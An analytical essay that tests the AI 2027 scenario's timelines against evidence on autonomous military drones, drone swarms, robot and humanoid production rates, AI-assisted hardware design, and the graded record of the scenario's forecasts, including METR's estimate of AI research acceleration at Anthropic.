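Russia sent 60 to 65 jet drones against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours, although drones do better at night. Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026) for the first week of December reports that the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin thinks the attacks were also experiments, meant to calibrate the drones' guidance and collect the footage of damage that residents post online. This is plausible because daylight is useful for testing cameras, but a wish to spread terror and exhaust air defences would also explain daytime attacks.

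The United Nations counted 372 civilians killed in Ukrainian-held territory in October, twice as many as a year earlier. The count covers every kind of weapon, and no public source separately counts deaths caused by drones that chose their own targets. Documented deaths from such drones are still far fewer than deaths from drones that people aimed.

Drones are also common in other current wars, including those in Sudan and Myanmar, but public evidence that they choose targets is much weaker there than in Ukraine.

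### Few real swarms

Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) counts drones as a swarm only if they exchange information, reassign targets when some of them are lost, and change their behaviour as a group. A hundred drones flying pre-planned routes are just a large salvo. By this standard, neither side has used swarms at scale, although reporters often call any large drone attack a swarm.

Russia sends hundreds of Shaheds, long-range drones of Iranian design that weigh about 200 kilograms, but they are not coordinated, and each one generally follows its own route. Ukraine has achieved some coordination, though in smaller groups. In September 2025, Firstpost's *Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how to attack Russian military* (2025) covered reports of three drones that worked out the timing of a strike among themselves. Militarnyi mentions groups of three, eight and as many as 25, in which an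 operator sets the mission and the area while the drones divide up scouting and attack.

Israel's army had already used groups of small drones to find targets in Gaza in May 2021, which has also been called the first use of a combat swarm. People decided whether to attack.

The gap between promises and use has been widest at Kronshtadt, a Russian company. In 2021 it presented a large drone that would direct up to ten small ones and give them new tasks in flight. CSIS found no evidence that Russia ever used such a system, and Ukrainian soldiers it interviewed hadn't seen one. Russia often tries half-finished weapons in combat, so CSIS reasonably takes the lack of evidence as a sign that the swarm never got past the concept stage. By August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

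Drones can carry out a damaging attack without swarming. In June 2025 Ukraine used 117 small drones to attack air bases deep inside Russia, in an operation known as Spiderweb. Militarnyi attributes its success to 18 months of planning rather than to any intelligence shared among the drones.

Whether swarms exist therefore depends on how many drones a swarm must have. A group of eight would meet Manifold's minimum of five. The draft question about insect-sized drones requires a thousand, though they don't have to coordinate. A coordinated group of a thousand would be 40 times the size of the largest one Militarnyi mentions.

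### The Pentagon's targets

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. According to American press reports, the Pentagon had received hundreds by then.

Replicator missed its goal even though it mostly bought existing designs. The word "autonomous" in its description referred more to how the machines moved than to who chose their targets. In 2025 the Pentagon handed the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. A separate effort, the Drone Dominance Program, aims for tens of thousands of small drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. The program counts drones toward these goals regardless of how autonomous they are, so the Pentagon could meet them without fielding any weapons that choose their own targets.

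In *AI 2027*, two armies have swarms of a completely new kind of drone within one to two years of superintelligence. The Pentagon's Replicator program needed about two years to deliver hundreds of fairly conventional machines. But Ukraine has budgeted for millions of drones in a single year, because it is at war and buys whatever works. The Pentagon's slowness is partly due to peacetime habits, and the governments in the scenario waive the usual rules. Replicator is therefore good evidence against a fast rollout under normal procurement, but much weaker evidence against one in an arms race.

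### Drones that hunt drones

The scenario also predicts defence by drone, which has come true early, though with larger drones. Ukraine uses interceptors, small fast drones that destroy other drones in the air. *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) includes a picture of a Russian jet drone in the sights of a Ukrainian interceptor called the Sting-S. Ukraine shoots down that 55% of jet drones by all methods, not just with interceptors. At that rate, 27 out of 60 jet drones would get through. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, says Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027.

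Interception has become common enough for civilians to take part. Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026) for late October reports that Nova Poshta, Ukraine's largest private delivery company, now shoots down Shaheds. Most interception still involves people. The Starshield restrictions would hardly have mattered if interceptors could find and chase targets on their own.

The closest thing to the scenario's bird-sized hunters is a mosquito-killing drone being developed by the French start-up Tornyol. The 40-gram quadcopter, a little heavier than a house sparrow, detects flying insects by ultrasound and shreds them with its propellers. In July 2026 the company released a video of the drone's first mid-air kill. The founder releases a moth in a small white room, and the drone chases it for several seconds before ramming it, according to *Mosquito-killing drone blasts bloodsuckers to bits*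 (DeGeurin, 2026).

Like many of the insect-scale robots, the drone relied on equipment in the room. A separate array of 380 microphones tracked the target, and a personal computer sent the drone its commands, according to InternetUA's *Інженери створили крихітний дрон, який може збивати комарів у повітрі* (2026). Tornyol said it would start moving the system on board within weeks. The array can detect mosquitoes up to 8 metres away, or within a circle of about 200 square metres. The company wants one drone to guard up to five acres, a hundred times that area, in three-minute patrols between charges.

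A moth in a white room is an easy target. Outdoors, the drone would have to cope with wind, leaves and many harmless insects. Tornyol still already takes orders at $1,100 per drone, and the scenario's hunter drones are closer to existing than the insect-sized drones they are meant to hunt.

### Early autonomy in ordinary sizes

*AI 2027* puts its killer drones after superintelligence. If the accounts from Chasiv Yar and Zaporizhzhia are right, autonomous killing began before the scenario was published, using cheap computers and narrow software that can recognise a few kinds of object. Armies' reluctance to let software choose targets, and the difficulty of building that software, now seem much weaker obstacles than some people expected.

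The median forecast for the Metaculus question about G-20 countries is May 2031, which appears to be years too late. CSIS thinks Russia, a G-20 member, has probably already fielded a fully autonomous weapon, though it is up to Metaculus to decide whether the V2U meets the question's criteria.

This raises the question's 30% ceiling on the probability of insect-sized drones by 2029, perhaps to nearly 100%, but it doesn't make them any easier to build.

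The drones in these cases are all far larger than an insect. The lightest attack drones in wide use weigh several hundred grams, around a hundred times the 5-gram limit in the draft question, and most weigh kilograms. The small computers that investigators found in Zaporizhzhia typically draw 7 watts or more, over three times the power that the muscles of MIT's sunflower robot use to hover. Software for a single narrow task could run on less, however.

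Engineers at war have also had strong reasons to make drones cheaper, faster, longer-ranged and harder to jam, and almost none to make them as small as insects. Russia's newest drones, for example, are jets. Two armies that try almost everything would probably have shown some interest in tiny weapons if these offered a large advantage and were nearly feasible.

The draft question also requires a drone that can select and attack a person. In Zaporizhzhia, the software searched for something like a propane tank, which is large, doesn't move and looks much the same everywhere. Only the test near Chasiv Yar and the disputed attack in Libya involved drones that may have selected people, and no one recorded them doing so in either case.

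## How much could AI speed up the design and production of robots?

*AI 2027* predicts swarms of insect-sized drones only one to two years after superintelligence. At the usual pace, designing and mass-producing a machine that no laboratory can build today would take much longer, so the forecast depends on AI speeding up both steps. Most of the published argument is about production, and about robots in general rather than tiny ones.

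### The case for an industrial explosion

People who expect robot production to take off usually argue that labour limits growth. If a country builds more machines without more workers to run them, the extra machines soon stand idle. If AI did the thinking and robots did the physical work, factories could make their own workforce and growth would compound. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that human-level AI would be enough for this to happen.

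*AI 2027* adds much faster designers and managers. In the scenario, the collective of Agent-5 copies has lived through a century in six months by mid-2028. The copies design robots that are better and cheaper than existing ones, and car factories convert to make them. Those robots help build better factories, which make more advanced robots, until the robot economy is as large as the human one. The AI Futures Project says it basically agrees with a similar argument from the research group Forethought. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages: AI directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and eventually machines build things at the molecular scale.

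In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander illustrates the comparison with the Second World War using Willow Run, a bomber factory that the American government asked Ford to build. Three years after the request, it was finishing a bomber every hour. Ford had nearly unlimited money and political support, talented managers, and factories and staff to draw on. Alexander expects a superintelligence to get all of these, since investors would rush to fund it and governments would fear falling behind. *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligence could do in one year what wartime officials did in three. Alexander is sceptical of that assumption, though he says his objections are only vague rules of thumb.

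Ford also had a proven design to work from. Another company had designed the B-24 bomber, which first flew in 1939. Willow Run is good evidence of how fast a rich country can copy a working machine, but the makers of insect-sized drones would have no working design to copy.

### Car factories and insects

The AI Futures Project draws a comparison with a car factory, which makes its own weight in cars in under a year. The factory could copy itself in that time by making factory equipment instead, but only if a kilogram of equipment takes as much work to make as a kilogram of car.

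But a car factory doesn't make its own steel, glass, tyres or chips. To copy itself fully, it would have to copy its suppliers' factories too. A kilogram of precision machinery also takes more work to make than a kilogram of car door.

Comparing robots with cars by weight gives an estimate of the industrial capacity available to build robots. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* starts with the roughly 90 million cars the world makes each year, at 1,500 kilograms each. If a robot weighs 80 kilograms and half the capacity is lost in conversion, the same factories could make about 840 million robots a year. The scenario in *AI 2027* requires only 12 million a year, so by this measure, converting 1.4% of the world's car production would be enough.

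The other comparison is with living things. A fruit fly grows from egg to adult in about ten days and lays hundreds of eggs, so with enough food a fly population can double several times in a month. The AI Futures Project suggests that the number of very advanced robots might eventually double in weeks too, or even twice a day, like artificial algae.

Insects show that physics allows small flying machines that copy themselves quickly. But they are a poor guide to what a factory can do. Unlike any robot, an insect is made of cells that each contain the machinery for making more cells, and its food comes ready-made from other living things.

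The insect comparison also has little bearing on the 2029 drones. In the story, the special economic zones open around the middle of 2028 and make a million robots a month by December. They would double their output in about a year on their own, or somewhat faster by trading with the rest of the economy. An economy that doubles yearly grows by about 40% in half a year, so nearly all of those million robots a month would have to come from converted factories rather than from robots building robots.

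### Counting every supplier

Binder deals with the missing suppliers with the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry uses. Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed the method, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

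A version with a single industry shows the idea:

growth per year = s / k

Here s is the share of output that goes into extra machines and buildings, and k is how many years of output it takes to build the existing ones. Suppose k is 2. If people consume most of what they make and repairs take most of the rest, s might be 0.05, and the economy grows 2.5% a year. If s rises to 0.7 because robots can staff any number of new factories, the economy grows 35% a year and doubles in a little over two years.

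Binder does this for all 402 industries at once to find the fastest rate at which they could grow together. They could double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If half the output went to people instead of new factories, doubling would take 20 months. This is much better evidence than the estimate based on the weight of cars, and the two figures are nearly the same.

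But it describes an automated economy that already exists. When Binder models how that economy starts, robots and the machine tools that make them are scarce, so investors bid up the price of both. Electricity generation takes about four years to double, and robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units "within a few years". The model therefore supports the scenario's scale but not its speed, although it leaves out the superintelligent designers that the scenario relies on.

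Binder responds to the usual objections to an industrial explosion. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so scarcer minerals would hardly slow growth. A country that banned the robots would fall behind its rivals economically. These are good replies to the claim that such an explosion is impossible.

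They don't help much against someone who thinks it will start slowly. Binder accepts that companies might take a few years to put the technology to use, but calls this a rounding error next to the uncertainty over whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. A delay of a few years is enough to make a forecast about 2029 wrong.

### The first year

Building robots in large numbers also takes time after the technology works. A contributor to Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects 10 to 20 years between a humanoid prototype with all of a person's abilities and a fleet of 100 million or a billion. The contributor bases this estimate on Waymo, whose driverless taxis basically work, but which will need years to build enough of them and get permission to run them.

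The scenario avoids part of this problem because it needs far fewer robots and its governments waive the permits, but the building work still has to be done. Epoch AI examined what would happen if robots became able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027, when superintelligence arrives in *AI 2027*. Its researchers assumed that money would be no obstacle but that ordinary people would run the factories.

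A new factory would take six to nine months to build in China, where Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Most Western countries need at least two years, although Ford converted a plant in Louisville to electric cars in eight to ten months. If the scenario's zones began converting factories in mid-2028, the fastest conversions would barely be finished by December 2028.

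Robot workers wouldn't help much at this stage either, because each country could hire enough people to do the work. Epoch AI estimates that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 workers to build the factories and up to 120,000 to run them.

Parts are a tighter limit. Most of a humanoid's joints need a reducer, a precision gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. The world makes about 3 million reducers of one common type a year, and each humanoid needs six, so today's supply is enough for 500,000 humanoids. The scenario's 12 million would take 24 times as many reducers. Epoch AI thinks a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible under heavy demand, but only by 2030.

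Overall, it estimates that by the end of 2030, 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. In *AI 2027*, production reaches 12 million robots a year two years earlier. If those robots are humanoids, superintelligence would have to fit at least three years of work into one, the same speedup that Alexander doubts.

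Someone who expects a fast takeoff could object that this argument assumes a fixed design. Superintelligent engineers might avoid the gearbox shortage by designing robots with fewer joints, or with wheels instead of legs. Binder points out that factory robots don't need to look like people, and Epoch AI notes that better software has often made up for simple hardware. The objection is strong on gearboxes but weaker on time, because a new design would need its own parts, tests and production lines. A threefold speedup doesn't seem impossible, but there is no historical evidence that better management alone can deliver it.

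### How many doublings would it take?

Readers can use production figures to check the scenario's timetable before 2028, but sources disagree on the number of humanoids. Fortune (2026) cites the research firm Omdia's figure of just over 13,000 for 2025, while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives 16,000.

Counts of humanoid robot shipments differ more for the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one worldwide count of 19,100, another of more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of more than 30,000 from China alone. The market researcher IDC counted more than 19,000 from China, or 77.9% of the total, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). That implies about 24,000 worldwide. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments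 top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry committee's count of more than 40,000. Chinese industry groups have a reason to prefer large numbers, but the dispute matters less than it seems to, because the highest count is only about one doubling above the lowest.

The latest figure comes from DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), which reports Counterpoint's count of just over 16,000 humanoids between July and September 2026. Companies shipped as many in those three months as in all of 2025. That is about 5,300 a month, and the number of doublings needed to reach a million is

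log₂(1,000,000 / 5,300) ≈ 7.6.

Mid-August 2026 to mid-December 2028 is 28 months, so production would have to double every 3.7 months. If it instead started from a round 100,000 a year at the end of 2026, it would have to double 6.9 times in two years, or once every 3.5 months.

Shipments of humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research (2026), so they doubled about every six months. Between the first half of the year and the third quarter, the doubling time was closer to eight months. If production keeps doubling every six months, it will reach about 135,000 a month in December 2028 and a million a month in the spring of 2030. If it doubles every eight months, it will reach a million a month in the summer of 2031.

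Growth doesn't have to be steady in the scenario, because superintelligence arrives partway through. But if production doubles every eight months until December 2027, it will reach about 21,000 a month and then have to grow 47-fold in a year. The fastest wartime growth in Epoch AI's comparison was in American synthetic rubber production, which grew 4.65-fold a year. American fighter plane production grew 2.8-fold a year.

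Professional forecasts are much lower than the scenario's. IDC (2026) forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids by 2030, and Omdia thinks annual shipments of advanced robots could pass a million by the early 2030s. These forecasts may be too low, as others have been. Morgan Stanley, for example, raised its estimate for China's 2026 shipments from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). Even so, the scenario's rate for 2028 is more than 20 times IDC's forecast for 2030.

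### If drones count as robots

How much AI could speed up the design and production of robots depends heavily on which machines count as robots. The AI Futures Project writes of "a variety of robots" rather than humanoids alone, and in its scenario, armies of drones are coming out of the zones by late 2029 to speed up manufacturing.

Sales of older kinds of robot are growing slowly. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). China installed 354,000 of them, and the IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by only 5 to 10% a year through 2029, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Sales of professional service robots, such as those that move goods around warehouses, rose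 24% to almost 250,000 (IFR, 2026).

| Kind of robot | Recent output per month | Doublings to reach a million a month | Doubling time needed by December 2028 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 5,300 | 7.6 | 3.7 months | 6–8 months |
| Four-legged robots | 6,750 | 7.2 | 5.8 months | 10 months |
| Professional service robots | 21,000 | 5.6 | 7.4 months | 39 months |
| Industrial robots | 50,000 | 4.3 | 9.6 months | 80 months |
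| Drones | 1.3 million | None | Already there | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 2.75 million | None | Already there | 42 months |

The humanoid figure is for the third quarter of 2026, and the others are averages for 2025. The doubling times for the two federation categories assume that last year's growth continues.

If drones count as robots, the world has already passed the scenario's rate of robot production without superintelligence, though the scenario's figure covers only new production in the zones. War has driven much of the recent growth in military drones. Ukraine made 2 million drones in 2024, planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025 and budgeted for 9 million in 2026. These are different measures, but they suggest that its supply has doubled about once a year. Ukrainian intelligence thought Russia planned to make about 2 million small attack drones in 2025.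 Chinese companies, led by DJI, make most of the world's civilian drones and many of the parts that both armies use.

Drones are easier to scale up than humanoids because they have no precision gearboxes and don't need special factories. Ukraine began producing small attack drones in workshops. Epoch AI thinks production could reach 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030 after a surge in demand. So if someone already has a working design, the scenario's mass production of small flying machines is far more believable than its production of robots that can replace workers.

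### What robots can do in a factory

Robots must be skilled as well as numerous to build other robots. Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model in November 2026. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines and succeeded 96% of the time.

A 96% success rate is impressive for a real factory, but one failure in 25 is a lot for an assembly line. At that rate per step, the robot would finish a 20-step job without a mistake only 44% of the time. Picking and packing is also easier than assembling a gearbox.

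General-purpose language models are learning to control robots too. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave several of them a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The same model would probably do worse with a real robot, which can wear out or drop parts when its fingers get greasy.

Most humanoids still don't do factory work. IDC found that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. In Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026, manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehouses and logistics for 5%. Shops, theme parks and public spaces drove the growth in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES. Counterpoint had expected logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to take 72% of new humanoids in 2027. If that happens, the case for robots building robots will look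 much stronger.

Low prices could speed up robot production by raising demand. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. This holds only if the robot works as fast as a person and rarely breaks down, but many companies would buy one even if it took ten times as long to pay for itself.

### How much time can AI save in design?

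There are few measured cases of AI shortening hardware development, and some come from companies that sell the software. In December 2025 the American start-up Quilter reported that its AI had laid out the circuit boards for a small computer with more than 800 parts. People spent less than 40 hours on the work, compared with an estimated 400 or more without the AI, and the computer started on the first try. That is about a tenfold saving in labour on one stage of the project, but it didn't speed up the manufacturing of the boards.

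A search for battery materials shows the same limit. In 2024 Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government lab, reported that software had narrowed 32 million candidate materials to 18 in about 80 hours. Chemists then spent months making and testing the best one. This case is closer to what insect-sized drones need, because their main obstacle is getting enough power from a tiny battery.

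Suppose each new version of a robot takes ten weeks: six to design, two to make and two to test. An AI that did the design work instantly would cut this to four weeks, making development 2.5 times as fast. To make development ten times as fast, the AI would also have to shorten making and testing, or need fewer versions.

Superintelligent designers might well need fewer rounds of building and testing. They could simulate each robot more accurately, learn more from every failure and have laboratories build a hundred versions at once. Software can also improve an existing robot, as when MIT's trained controller made a flying robot more than five times as fast. But the need for experiments could still limit progress, as it does in the AI Futures Project's own story. There, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people, yet they speed up AI research only about 50-fold, because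 experiments need computing power. Experiments on hardware also need parts, and some of these experiments can't be hurried.

Tiny robots are easier to experiment on than most machines because they use little material, their flights are short and nobody gets hurt when they crash. But some tests can't be shortened much. At 330 beats a second, a wing hinge goes through about 12 million beats in ten hours of flight. Engineers can test a thousand hinges at once, but finding out whether one survives ten hours of normal use will take close to ten hours. Progress could still be very fast with delays of hours or days. Delays of weeks for new muscles or battery materials would slow it more, especially if each result determined what to try next.

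### Production at the scale of an insect

The comparison with car factories doesn't hold for insect-sized drones. A million one-gram drones weigh a tonne, less than a typical car. The difficulty is assembling a million sets of tiny parts accurately.

Phone factories are a better model. According to Epoch AI, the world makes about 7 billion cameras and 31 billion miniature mechanical sensors a year, so the sensors for a million drones would be a negligible share of output. But the artificial muscles, hinges, wings and high-voltage converters have no mass market, and researchers still do much of the assembly by hand.

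In 2012, Robert Wood's group at Harvard made the body of a robotic bee from stacked, laser-cut flat sheets that unfolded like a page in a pop-up book. The method could suit mass production, but a robot that works in the laboratory may still be hard to make in quantity. If assembly took 50 steps and each went right 99% of the time, about 40% of the robots would be faulty. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% per step would reduce that to about 5%. Factories achieve rates like this with familiar products, usually after long periods of adjustment. AI that could inspect every part and trace every fault to its cause might shorten those periods considerably.

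The draft question about the drones requires a thousand machines, far fewer than the scenario's million robots a month. If a technician needed a week to build each one by hand, 20 technicians could make a thousand in a year, without an industrial explosion or even a factory. Anyone who had a working design by the end of 2028 could probably manage that. In the illustrative chain of probabilities, mass production had a 50% chance once the design worked. Raising that to 80% lifts the total only from 2.5% to 4%, because the chain still includes a 30% chance of getting a working design.

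## How have AI 2027 and its rivals done so far?

*AI 2027* has no mass-produced robots before 2028, so nobody can check its factories or drones against events yet. But the scenario begins in 2025, and its early entries include predictions for specific dates about AI companies, test scores and computing power. Kokotajlo's team have graded those predictions twice. By their own estimate, real progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's speed in 2025 and had reached about 75% by the summer of 2026.

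### How the grading works

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, measure progress with a pace multiplier. At 1, reality is on the scenario's schedule, and at 0.5 it is moving half as fast. For a milestone with a date, one way to work it out is

pace = time the scenario allowed / time it really took

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in early April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June, but OpenAI reached that value in October. Counting to mid-June, the increase took six months instead of the predicted two and a half, or about 0.42 times the predicted pace. Lifland has given the team's own figure as 0.44.

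If the deadline passes before the predicted event happens, a grader can measure how much of the predicted progress has occurred. AI 2027 predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, up from about 72%. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. If the predicted scores rose in a straight line, progress was roughly 0.2 times as fast as predicted.

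The overall figure depends on how the grades are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 numerical predictions, sorted them into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The direct average is higher because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which mostly kept pace with the forecast. For example, if those seven formed one category and were all at 100%, and the other eight were split evenly among four categories and were all at 55%, the average over predictions would be 76% and the average over categories would be 64%.

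Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the category average because they are much less sure what a given amount of computing power will achieve than how much companies will have. That is a good reason, and the other average would have made their forecasts look better.

In July Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that newer data put the pace at about 75%. A month later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the first 65%, because the team had stopped grading some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which had done badly. Dropping them makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it may explain some of the apparent catching up.

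*Checking in on AI-2027*, written by an outside reader after six months, found reality about one month behind the scenario. Five months of progress in six is 0.83 times the scenario's pace, within the August range.

### What ran ahead and what fell behind

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
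| The same, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Length of coding task AI can do with 80% reliability | A central path in the team's model | 1.04 times as fast |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Largest training run | Keeps growing | Probably none much larger than GPT-4.5's |
| How much AI speeds up AI research, early 2026 | Rising from the level assumed in April 2025 | About 17% of the predicted pace |
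| Public concern about AI | Rising | Flat in the survey the team chose |

An error in the graph that the team published with the scenario complicates the result for coding tasks. The graph showed a curve that their model didn't produce, and against that curve, progress was only 0.66 times as fast as predicted.

The 17% is also less damning than it looks. Kokotajlo has explained that the team overestimated how much AI was speeding up research when the story began. The speedup then grew at about the expected rate but from a lower starting point, so it took most of 2025 to reach the level they had assumed for April.

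Most of the predictions without numbers were on pace. As AI 2027 predicted, coding agents took off, and the personal assistants of 2025 were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable and little used. A reader commenting on the February grades pointed out that some of these claims are too vague to grade. The team judged that the leading American company was zero to two months ahead of its rivals, rather than the three to nine months in the scenario, but didn't name it.

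AI 2027 has most clearly been wrong about people and governments. Lifland and colleagues call public concern their biggest error, although they suspect they chose a poor measure of it. They also say that "China Wakes Up", the mid-2026 entry in which the Chinese government consolidates its AI companies, doesn't seem to have happened. The forecast was about right on the gap between the best Chinese and American models, which is seven months instead of six. But the drones in the 2029 entry come from an arms race between governments, the part of the story with the weakest record so far.

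Neither round of grading covers robots, drones or any other physical weapon. The closest items are hacking and AI that could help terrorists design biological weapons. The team judged the biological weapons item to be on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their risk ratings. The predictions on computing power concern hardware, but only chips and data centres.

### The team's changing dates

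While the scenario was falling behind schedule in 2025, its writers moved their own forecasts later, then moved them earlier again in 2026. For most of this period they forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. This milestone is slightly less demanding than the scenario's superhuman coder.

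| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change to faster progress in coding than they had expected. New models could handle longer tasks. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the tasks an Automated Coder would need to handle, from those that take a person three years to those that take one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. That judgement about one product helped move his median by more than a year.

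In August the team added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They call this speedup the uplift and assume that the part above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. The number of doublings is

log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2

which takes about 21 months and ends in May 2028.

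The weakest input is the figure of 2 for how much AI speeds up developers. In an experiment by METR (2026), AI made developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR considers the result unreliable and probably too low, because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. Anthropic's staff reported an average speedup of 4 in April. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions. The formula predicts that the Automated Coder will arrive in May 2029 if the speedup is 1.2, and in September 2027 if it is 4.

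Two other methods, based on revenue and on the length of coding tasks, gave Kokotajlo similar dates. He took some comfort from this, though the team admit they might have unconsciously picked inputs that matched what they already believed. Their individual forecasts were still very uncertain. Lifland put the chance of an Automated Coder at 10% by June 2027 and at 90% only by October 2070.

They also changed what they were forecasting. Since August, their dates have assumed that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments or companies. The real-world chance that these things happen on time is lower, depending on how likely a slowdown is.

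The biggest change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows development. A company would rather rely on such AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

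In AI 2027, AI reaches the superhuman researcher stage around August 2027. The team explained in 2025 that the year in the title was only the most likely one, but they now think the scenario is roughly on schedule.

### The METR estimate behind the November forecast

The biggest reason for the change was a report by METR, whose staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

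The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, the company's models, including some it hasn't released, have gained about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI's own contribution to research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

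Lifland and colleagues turn this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, which is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. They calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's multiplier is higher, at 1.9 by the end of 2026, but it applies only to algorithms, while METR's estimate covers all progress, including the part that comes from more computing power. AI can't do much about that part yet, so a 1.7-fold speedup overall requires a larger one in algorithms.

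In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) extends this reasoning to estimate how much AI would have to speed up researchers' work. If AI doubles overall progress, it has to speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2 to 3. Algorithmic progress depends on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of that speedup, so the work has to go 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra raises this to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of 12. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

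METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take the 80% largely on trust. Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, objects that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. Brinsa also points out that in August Anthropic publicly put its speedup at less than 2, while its private report said the true figure was plausibly higher.

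The public data can support a less dramatic reading. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos model, with no lasting change in speed. The unreleased models are evidence against that reading. But in *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a 1.63-fold increase in speed fits the points quite well.

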